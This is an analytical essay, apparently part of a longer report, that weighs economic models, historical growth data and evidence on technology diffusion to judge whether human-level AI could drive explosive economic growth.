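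Combining automated research with more automated production makes an explosion much easier. Suppose AI does all research and machines have a weight of *c* in the rest of production. Doubling both research effort and the number of machines multiplies output by 2^(*c* + *r*). If *c* + *r* exceeds 1, output more than doubles, and people can invest the gain in more machines and research. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with an *r* of 0.32, *c* has to exceed 0.68. Capital's weight today is about a third, so machines would have to take over roughly half the work people now do.

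*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several kinds of research that help one another, such as work on chips and software. Higher output also pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Checking this condition requires knowing the share of income that goes to workers, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector.

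If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. A share of 8% would double the ordinary growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in ordinary production, because past research on chips has had much higher returns. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations give infinite output at a finite date. In practice, growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

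These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so abundant AI work can always make up for scarce human work. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited output from tasks with 13% of the weight would raise total output by only 15% if everyone else kept the same job. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. They add that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach very high output, and describe their finding as "a statement about possibility". The finding shows that explosive growth does not require AI to do nearly everything, but 13% would be a poor warning threshold for governments.

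Automated research is less powerful in other theories of growth. If each discovery has to wait for the last, research may approach a maximum speed that no number of AI researchers can exceed. Trammell and Korinek also discuss creative destruction. A company pays for research because a new product earns profits until a better one replaces it. If inventions came faster, each would earn money for less time, and companies might cut back on research. In one model that Trammell and Korinek cite, partly automating research even slows growth. This argument applies less to research by governments and armies, which do not need to recover their costs from customers.

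### How quickly machines take over the remaining work

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the most detailed case for slow acceleration. They call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest essential task limits total output. To estimate how much automation has contributed to growth, they divided US production into tasks that machines do and tasks that people do. Within tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in US private business up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit of better machines therefore came from using them for more tasks.

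Jones and Tonetti's measurement of when machines took over each task is fragile. They had no record of the dates, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic".

They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, and income becomes infinite around 2060. In that case growth still accelerates slowly for decades, because the explosion comes only when machines take over the last weak links. They warn that their numbers may change, and an earlier version of the paper was more cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes its findings that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

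Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, and instead predicts at least 30% because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers. The objection is fair for human-level AI, since machines might take over a large part of the economy within a few years of its arrival, faster than the computer industry ever automated. The weak-links model would still apply afterwards, but mainly to physical work and to services that customers insist on getting from a person.

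Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) goes further and assumes that AI can do any human task given enough computing power. As Bara explains, Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an additional unit of it. In the model, machines eventually take over all such work, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Bara changes one assumption, so that people still do the physical work. If physical work has half the weight in production and neither the workforce nor its productivity grows, output grows about half as fast as computing power. If computing power grew by 22% a year, output would then grow by about 10% a year.

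In Bara's formula, growth could reach 10%, about five times the usual US rate, even if humans still did every physical job. But the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between cognitive and physical work. With a lower elasticity, growth would slow as cognitive work became abundant. In either case, how long the physical bottleneck lasts depends largely on robots.

Growth could also take off before machines can do everything. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied scenarios in which automation finishes by a fixed date. Trammell and Korinek point out an implication of that work: if AI learns new tasks faster than companies can build machines, people will keep doing some tasks that machines could do. Each additional machine then frees a person to move to work that machines cannot yet do. While this lasts, growth is limited by the number of machines rather than by the tasks only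 humans can do, so the economy behaves almost as if automation were complete. This makes the early years of human-level AI especially hard to predict, since capability might spread through software much faster than anyone could build robots and data centres.

### Low estimates

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth over a decade, or less than 1% in total. He multiplied the share of jobs that AI is likely to affect by the fraction of tasks in those jobs that it could do and by the productivity gain per task, according to *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast from CEPR, a network of economists. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year.

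Korinek replies in the podcast that Acemoglu reasonably described the AI that existed in 2024. This seems right, because multiplying current shares by current gains cannot show what happens when the shares change. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difference across published forecasts. Low estimates are based only on recent models, while high ones assume AI with human-level abilities. An estimate of 0.07 points therefore illustrates how little a technology does for an economy when it improves a few tasks slightly, but it is no evidence against explosive growth after human-level AI.

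Ian Goldin of Oxford University makes a similar calculation in *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, October 2026). He accepts that AI could greatly raise productivity in manufacturing, law and banking. These sectors make up about 20% of the US and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%. He expects little effect on childcare, care for the elderly, construction and hospitality, and calls forecasts of 10–15% growth an illusion, "if not a delusion".

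His arithmetic is correct for the case he describes, and even a little generous. If the other four-fifths of the economy were poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be only 11% to 13%, depending on whether workers could change industries. Still, a 20% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.8 percentage points a year and nearly double US growth for that decade.

However, the calculation assumes partial automation. Human-level AI would affect industries well beyond law and banking, since every industry has managers, designers, planners and accountants. It would also help engineers develop robots for building sites and care homes. The argument also gives no reason why productivity would double in the affected industries and then stop rising. Goldin's estimate is plausible for AI that makes some professionals twice as productive, but it does not cover AI that can replace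 most workers.

His argument is stronger for personal services. Korinek has suggested that people might still want humans to provide childcare, sport, art and religious services even if machines could (noted in Trammell and Korinek). Such preferences would be a permanent bottleneck. If these services made up 10% of spending and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, output could still rise at least tenfold, so the preferences would limit the eventual size of the economy more than its growth in the first few years.

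Korinek and colleagues connected the low and high estimates in three scenarios published in September 2026. The scenarios come from an institute at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in AI, though the views are the authors' own. All three use the same model, with an elasticity of 0.5, and differ mainly in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it raises productivity. In the modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the substantial scenario, which is close to what the median respondent expected in a survey of 10,980 US adults. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher and growth reaches 15% a year.

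Growth reaches 15% in that scenario even though the model includes no rapid progress in robotics and almost no benefit from automated research. Physical tasks hold research back, so faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the weak-links paper. Their results differ mainly because the extreme scenario assumes that AI takes over work much faster. The 15% growth comes from that rapid takeover and would not continue once the takeover slowed, unless machines could also do most of the remaining work. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

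| Model or estimate | What AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Some tasks, at the productivity gains of about 2024 | About 0.07 points more growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | The same approach with different data | 0.7 points more growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Takes over tasks as machines have since 1950 | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | Growth of 15% a year in 2030 |
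| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pattern | Takes over tasks as fast as in the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Davidson and colleagues, simulation | All software research and 5% of other work | Singularity within six years |

### What GDP would miss

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what people pay for, so it could misrepresent a transformation. A parent who uses AI to teach a child or plan a family's finances adds little to GDP, however valuable the help is. Korinek and colleagues therefore leave such household uses out of their results.

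Falling prices also make growth hard to measure. Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy* reports that US spending on computing power for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. Adjusted for better models and algorithms, AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year, so a dollar bought roughly nine times as much AI each year as the year before. Suppose AI accounted for 1% of all spending, and economic growth were calculated by weighting logarithmic growth rates by spending. AI would then add about 3 percentage points to growth if statisticians counted the improvement in quality, but less than one point if they missed it.

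Even perfectly measured GDP would give abundant goods little weight. In the two-input example, a hundredfold increase in machine work raises output by 98%. If that work were making drones, an army could have a hundred times as many drones even though the economy had not quite doubled. GDP would correctly reflect that people were still short of other things, but it would be a poor guide to the balance of power. Low GDP growth after human-level AI would therefore not prove that little had changed. The output of particular industries and the pace of research would be more informative about the balance of power.

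### Interest rates, share prices and early signs

Investors stand to profit from predicting explosive growth correctly. If they expected it, long-term interest rates should rise for two reasons. First, people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Second, machines would be very profitable, and Trammell and Korinek point out that the interest rate must equal the return on capital, since otherwise investors would buy machines instead of lending. In the example where each unit of capital produced 1.2 units of output a year, that return would be 120% before depreciation, so nobody would lend at 3%.

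Low interest rates are therefore evidence against the view that explosive growth is certain and close, but much weaker evidence against a modest chance of it. Suppose a 30-year bond that pays a fixed amount after inflation would yield 2% in an ordinary future. If explosive growth began within ten years, the bond would be almost worthless compared with what investors could have earned elsewhere. An investor who gave that outcome a 10% chance would pay about 10% less for the bond, which would raise its yield only to about 2.4%. At a 50% chance, the yield would be about 4.4%. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy can easily hide the smaller increase.

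A rise in interest rates would be ambiguous too. Goldin, in The Korea Times, thinks data centres could push up energy prices, inflation and interest rates while slowing the economy. Rates could therefore rise even if the AI boom were disappointing.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. A company whose profits grow steadily is worth next year's profit divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate. A company that will earn $100 million next year, grows by 2% a year and faces a required return of 7% is worth $2 billion. If explosive growth raised both rates by 28 percentage points, the company would still be worth $2 billion. High prices for AI companies show that investors expect those companies to earn large profits, perhaps at the expense of others, but are weak evidence about growth in the whole economy. Goldin considers the prices inflated and expects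 a crash. A crash would not rule out explosive growth, since investors can overpay for the first companies to sell a technology that later transforms the economy.

Ordinary economic data showed no sign of explosive growth when Trammell and Korinek revised their review in September 2025. Growth was not rising, information technology's share of the capital stock was not soaring, and capital's share of income had increased only modestly. Supply chains for robots and computer equipment showed little evidence of the rapid expansion that self-building factories would need. How reassuring this is depends on how explosive growth would begin. An expansion led by robots would appear in orders for machines, metals and power stations years before it transformed total output. If automated AI research came first, it could happen inside a few companies and barely affect national statistics until its products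 reached the rest of the economy.

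## What the long record of economic growth shows

Economic growth has sped up over the past ten thousand years. Before 1500 the world economy took about nine centuries to double, whereas it doubled between 2000 and 2019. A tenfold acceleration looks less outlandish against this record than against the last 150 years, in which growth in rich countries has stayed near 2% a year. Some researchers infer that growth will probably speed up again, but their case depends on estimates for ancient economies that nobody measured at the time.

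### Doubling times since the Stone Age

Many long-run studies use the work of the economist J. Bradford De Long. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person. He published three versions, which differ in their assumptions about early incomes and about goods invented since 1800. They imply these doubling times for world output:

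| Period | Main kind of economy | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | Foraging | About 200,000 |
| 10,000–5000 BC | Foraging, with farming spreading | 11,000–16,000 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | Farming | 970–980 |
| AD 1–1500 | Farming | 900–1,130 |
| 1500–1800 | Farming, with growing trade | 150–190 |
| 1800–1900 | Industry spreading | 38–60 |
| 1900–1950 | Industrial | 26–36 |
| 1950–2000 | Industrial | 15–18 |

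The ranges understate the uncertainty, because all three versions use the same population figures. No measured world incomes exist before 1820. De Long noticed that from 1820 until the Second World War, population grew faster when incomes were higher, and he used that relationship to infer earlier incomes from population growth. His early output figures therefore depend mostly on population estimates. He notes that the published population estimates agree closely, but that this does not make them correct.

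New goods make growth since 1800 hard to measure. De Long judged that three-quarters of present spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth in income since then by four. That choice accounts for most of the gap between 38 and 60 years in the nineteenth century. In *WEEK 2*, course notes written 28 years later, DeLong (2026) still calls his long-run figures "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

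### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration as a feedback loop between population and technology. Once someone has an idea, any number of people can use it. So if each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large will improve technology twice as fast. In a poor farming society, better technology feeds more children instead of making everyone richer, so the population grows too.

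Land limits how many people a given improvement can feed. If landowners receive a third of output, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people at the same income. Combining the two steps gives

growth rate of population = (*g* / land's share) × population,

where *g* measures how inventive each person is. The growth rate rises in proportion to population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

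Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster, using 37 periods since one million BC, and found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth. Starting from 900 million people in 1800, this implies a first doubling in 106 years, a second in 53 and a third in 26, with an infinite population by about 2012. The first two doublings took roughly 120 and 50 years, close to the prediction, but the third was still incomplete in 2000, after 30 years.

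Kremer also tested this on regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced fastest. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. Chance would give that order one time in 24. However, four regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers. Kremer's simple equation, adjusted to match the Old World, predicts a sixth of the population density he reports for the Americas. The adjusted equation also assumes that each additional person has about six times the effect that his population data suggest.

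The loop accelerates only if new ideas support additional people faster than further ideas become harder to find. In the notation used earlier for research, λ/β has to exceed land's share of output. Modern estimates by Bloom and colleagues put λ/β at about 0.31, and Kremer considers a third a generous figure for land's share. With a land share of a third, the loop would fall just short of accelerating, but it would accelerate if the share were a quarter. The theory is plausible, but it does not guarantee that growth sped up throughout the farming era.

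### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson sees a few long periods of steady growth instead of one continuous acceleration. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted several exponential curves to De Long's series, after replacing the oldest population figures. In his preferred fit, output doubles every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector, and the whole economy speeds up as that sector comes to dominate it.

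To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumes that it will speed up growth by about as much as farming and industry did. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those numbers gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the final version of his paper, Hanson writes more cautiously that history "weakly suggests" a mode in which the economy doubles in days.

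The forecast's apparent precision comes from the 6.3-year doubling time, which implies a growth rate the world economy has never sustained. In Hanson's fit, the industrial mode overtakes the old one in 2020, which implies growth of almost 6% a year by then. Actual growth averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019, and De Long's allowance for new goods would add only about 0.7 points. Under Hanson's rule, the observed doubling time of 19 years implies that the economy would double in about five months in the next mode. That would still be explosive growth, but the doubling time is roughly ten times as long as he forecast.

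Hanson's dates for the next growth mode are even less reliable. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson also tested his method by using data up to 1900 to predict growth over the twentieth century. His simpler fit, a sum of four exponential curves, predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred fit predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition 40 years too late.

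### Roodman's projection

David Roodman, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, built the most careful statistical model of the whole series. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out random shocks, his equation is

growth rate = *s* · *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is steady. If *B* is anything above 0, growth accelerates and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so growth becomes 46% faster each time the economy doubles.

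Roodman then added randomness, so that a plague or a burst of invention affects all later growth, and simulated 10,000 histories. Some of the simulated economies reached infinite output by 3000 BC, and others had not by AD 5000. When the simulations started from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the same model gives a 50% chance of 30% annual growth by 2043.

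The narrow range depends on the equation being right, and Roodman's own checks give reasons to doubt that it is. When he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of simulations. Output was again surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, then surprisingly low at all four dates since 1990. His fitted curve implies growth of more than 6% a year in 2019, well above the actual rate. If the same equation starts from actual growth since 2000 and leaves out shocks, output reaches infinity around 2060.

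Roodman does not expect infinite output at any date. A model can describe one range of conditions well and fail outside it. His equation ignores the time that inventions take to spread, and including that delay would rule out infinite output, as Ord's minimum generation time does. The equation also leaves out natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy boomed and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard theory implies and could shoot up or plunge. He considers AI the most likely cause of a new acceleration.

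Roodman (2026) keeps the median of 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* and contrasts it with a forecast based on present conditions, in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less. He argues in the online discussion *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that even a little weight on the historical model should make people take extreme outcomes more seriously. This seems a better use of the model than predicting a date.

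### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

All three readings rely on much the same evidence about the distant past. Hanson used De Long's output series, and De Long took his population figures from Kremer. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also examined archaeological data and found almost no evidence that the modern acceleration continued an ancient trend. A one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

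An error in a single population estimate can determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down within the farming era. Kremer's table has 170 million people alive in AD 1, which implies that population doubled every 980 years in the 5,000 years before and every 1,130 years in the 1,500 years after. If the true number was 50% higher, the later doubling time was about 2,000 years, so growth slowed sharply. If the table's figure is 50% too high, the later doubling time was under 800 years, so growth sped up. When Garfinkel fitted population data up to 1700, his estimate of the exponent that corresponds to *B* ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with steady growth.

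The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that steady growth since 10,000 BC is hard to reconcile with even rough population figures. In Kremer's table, population grew about 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700. At that pace it would have grown about 1,800-fold in the ten thousand years before, but the table shows roughly 40-fold growth. Christiano accepts that a large error in the figure for AD 1 would weaken the argument. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, that pace would imply about 100-fold growth in the earlier period, which is much easier to believe. His arithmetic therefore makes constant growth unlikely but does not rule it out. It is also consistent with a single jump when farming spread, followed by thousands of years at a steady rate, which is roughly the pattern in De Long's figures. Christiano also argues that one smooth curve needs fewer assumptions than three separate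 ones. Garfinkel answers that foraging, farming and industrial societies differed so much in energy, tools and institutions that one simple equation for all of them would be surprising.

Hanson's neat periods also have problems. *Aboriginal population soared before European settlement*, an article in The Conversation, describes radiocarbon evidence suggesting that population growth in Australia rose sharply from about 3,500 years ago, among people who had no large-scale farming. Some archaeologists suspect that erosion has destroyed older sites and exaggerated the rise, but the rise still appears in a model that allows for lost sites. If it was real, forager populations did not all grow at one steady rate.

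This dispute matters less than it seems for the years after human-level AI. A smooth trend would suggest that growth is due to accelerate again. If growth came in separate jumps, the date of the next one is uncertain, but the earlier jumps show that growth can change abruptly, and Hanson's version leads to a forecast of even faster growth than Roodman's.

### The slowdown and falling birth rates

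World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown. In the model, technology eventually improves too fast for population to keep up, so incomes rise. Above some level of income, families have fewer children as they become richer. More output then no longer leads to more people, which breaks the feedback loop between population and technology.

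The same break can explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate. Ideas become harder to find, so the number of people looking for them has to keep rising just to maintain the pace. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that one theory can therefore account for both ten thousand years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth. During the acceleration, societies could turn output into more labour as well as more capital and technology, but they mostly can no longer increase labour this way.

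AI that can stand in for people would restore the loop, because companies could spend their revenue on more AI workers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also raises this possibility, though it otherwise expects low birth rates to hold growth down. The new loop could be much stronger than the old one. Land took perhaps a third of output in farming societies, but natural resources take only about 5% in one of the models of full automation described earlier, far below the threshold of 0.31.

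This argument works only if AI can replace people in most work, including research, and the ancient data can't settle whether it can. The argument depends very little on that data, so someone could reject every population estimate before 1500 and still accept it.

### What the Industrial Revolution shows

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but growth in Britain rose gradually over decades. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, as summarised by Garfinkel, expanding trade first raised English wages, especially through textile manufacturing. High wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth developing, though coal contributed little to growth before the nineteenth century. According to Kremer, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over that century. If spread evenly, this is an increase of 0.015 percentage points a year, too small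 to notice from one year to the next.

For the world as a whole, the delay was longer. In De Long's series without the allowance for new goods, average income rose from $662 in 1750 to $788 in 1850 and $6,103 in 2000, all in 1990 dollars. Only about 2% of the increase had happened by 1850. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, calls the change dramatic because it took less than two centuries after thousands of years of near-stagnation, though people who lived through its first fifty years had less reason to call it dramatic.

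The Industrial Revolution supports the view that a technology changes the economy far more in its aftermath than when it arrives. But this aftermath lasted for generations, and the economy barely changed in the first decade or two after Watt's patent. The case is therefore evidence against upheaval soon after human-level AI, unless events now move much faster.

The next transition might take only a few years if the length of a transition depends on how fast the economy was already growing. The main acceleration of the industrial transition took about 150 years, from 1750 to 1900, which is a sixth of the farming era's doubling time. A sixth of today's doubling time is about three years. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson similarly expects the next change of growth mode to take less than five years. If the length depends instead on how long people take to retrain, rebuild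 factories and change laws, the next transition could still last decades. We can't tell which is right from the two earlier transitions, because people had to do the work in both.

### Reasoning from two or three cases

Growth in world output has accelerated sharply twice, with the spread of farming and then of industry. Hanson adds a third case, the growth of animal brains, which is not an economic process. Two cases are enough to answer the objection that 30% growth is impossible because it has never happened. In 1500 the same reasoning would have ruled out 3% growth. A tenfold acceleration would also be smaller than the earlier two, which were roughly 200-fold and 50-fold.

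Two past transitions provide very little evidence about how likely another is. World output doubled about 20 times between one million BC and 2000. If each doubling had the same chance of starting a new growth mode, two transitions in 20 doublings would imply a 10% chance per doubling. The chance of another transition within the next four doublings, which would take until about 2095 at the recent pace, would then be 34%. The 95% confidence interval for that 34% runs from about 5% to 78%, and it does not account for uncertainty about the ancient data or about what counts as a transition.

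## How quickly societies take up a new technology

How long the next change in growth takes depends largely on whether organisations can change faster than they did in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, expect it to take decades. Their claim is about the delay between AI gaining a capability and that capability affecting society, so it could hold for very capable AI too. Their label, "normal technology", is easy to misunderstand. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that some of the systems they have in mind would be close to AGI and therefore hardly normal.

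### From a new method to a changed economy

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four things that people often confuse. *Invention* produces new AI methods, and *innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of that use, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the first three with software. Large language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and the early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps.

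Each step in developing and adopting a technology has its own maximum speed. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades of similar trial and error because developers could not safely put thousands of untested cars on the road. Organisations also keep much of their knowledge in people's heads, so a product that works in one company may have to learn again in the next.

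If the steps happen one after another, speeding up the first saves little time. For example, if invention takes two years, product development takes five and the remaining steps take 20, instant invention would cut the total from 27 years to 25. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. They expect different industries to change at different times, so no short period after human-level AI arrives would be especially important.

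Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from medicine. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. They also listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Such caution is reasonable when mistakes can do serious harm and the software is hard to inspect.

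### Steam and electricity

Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine for pumping mines in 1712, 57 years before Watt's patent. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most after 1850. Early engines burned a lot of coal, and water power remained a good alternative for many mills.

Electricity spread faster. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) traces its spread from Thomas Edison's first generating stations in 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in US manufacturing. The share reached about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, but passed 50% only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity surged between 1919 and 1929.

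Much of the delay had to do with factory design. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Many owners first used electric motors to drive groups of machines through the same shafts and belts, which added equipment without changing how anyone worked. The large gains came from the *unit drive*, in which every machine has its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of production instead of around a shaft, but they had to work out new layouts, and managers had to train workers differently.

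A second reason for the delay is arithmetical. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a fraction *s*, and firms use it for a share *f* of production. Average cost is then 1 − *sf* times its old level, and productivity grows at the rate

*s* · (yearly increase in *f*) / (1 − *sf*).

If adoption follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the share of production using the new technology rises fastest when it reaches 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later, at a share of about 54% for a cost saving of 30%, because average costs fall as adoption spreads and each further saving is a larger percentage of them. When the share is only 2%, the technology adds about a fifteenth as much to productivity growth as it does at the peak. David cites the general result to explain why weak early productivity figures are a poor guide to a technology's eventual effect.

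His dates are also consistent with a faster transition than the 40-year wait usually described. Engineers did not have the main components of a universal electricity supply until around 1902 or 1903. The real price of power fell by 1.3% a year in the decade before that, by 6.8% a year in the decade after, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Electricity was incomplete and expensive for about half of the 40 years, and the productivity surge came roughly 16 years after the system was complete. Human-level AI would start with a distribution network already in place, although the AI might also be expensive at first.

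Although the technology spread slowly, its gains were concentrated in one decade, long after its invention. If AI followed the same pattern, some short period would still matter a great deal, but people could not predict its timing from the date human-level AI arrived.

David warns against forecasting from parallels between computers and electric motors. He found that computers' share of the services US businesses got from their equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997. The share of factory power from motors that drove individual tools and machines grew almost exactly as fast between 1899 and 1914. He thinks such matches are more likely to be coincidences than signs of a common mechanism, and that the path of a technology depends on decisions people have yet to make. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about whether AI will transform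 society differ less about the technology than about how technological change works and over what period to judge it.

### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". David lists three explanations economists gave: the statistics were missing the gains, computers were less useful than enthusiasts claimed, or the transition would be long and costly. All three could apply to AI.

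Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a major new technology can make measured productivity dip and then climb, tracing the shape of a J. A firm that adopts the technology has to invest in new procedures, retrained staff and reorganised data, which accountants rarely record as assets. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and a yearly output of $10 million. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI, output falls to $9 million and measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the firm has built something valuable. If all 100 then return to production and the new methods raise output to $11.5 million, measured productivity rises by 28% from its low point. That figure overstates the improvement, because part of the extra output is a return on the unrecorded investment.

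The theory is plausible but hard to test early on, because useful and useless technologies can produce the same dip in productivity. David notes that firms also spend heavily on methods they later abandon, and that no market mechanism guarantees a recovery. Firms that finished reorganising some time ago offer a better test than national averages, since their productivity should already be rising if the theory is right.

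### AI use in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of how far AI has spread depend on what surveys measure. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study that the Knight essay cites estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI made those hours about a quarter more productive. The same study found faster adoption than for personal computers, which 20% of adults used within three years of the first mass-market model. But computers were expensive and chatbots can be free, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much people changed the way they worked.

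According to a US Census Bureau survey, 22% of businesses used AI in July 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same question. At that pace, half of firms would use AI by early 2031. The question does not measure how much a firm uses AI, so a company where one manager drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI. In the diffusion formula, AI's contribution to growth would be about three-fifths of its peak if AI did 22% of all work, but barely noticeable at 2% of working hours.

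McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This could be the early part of a J-curve, or firms may be buying agents that don't help much. Competition could also hold profits down if rivals adopt the same tools and pass the savings on to customers.

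Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no increase in downloads. The first two figures fit a simple model in which writing code used to take about 36% of the effort behind a release, AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else took as long as before. In this model, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. More downloads would also require people to want more software.

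Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide work into three layers: deciding what to make, making it and delivering it. AI compresses the middle layer, and they argue that better AI alone will not automate the other two. They chose software as a test because adoption has been exceptionally rapid there and regulation is light. But deciding which feature to build and checking that it works are largely cognitive tasks, which human-level AI could do by definition. The remaining obstacle would be the customer's wish to hold a person responsible. Evidence from AI below human level cannot settle how much of the delay would remain once AI passes that level.

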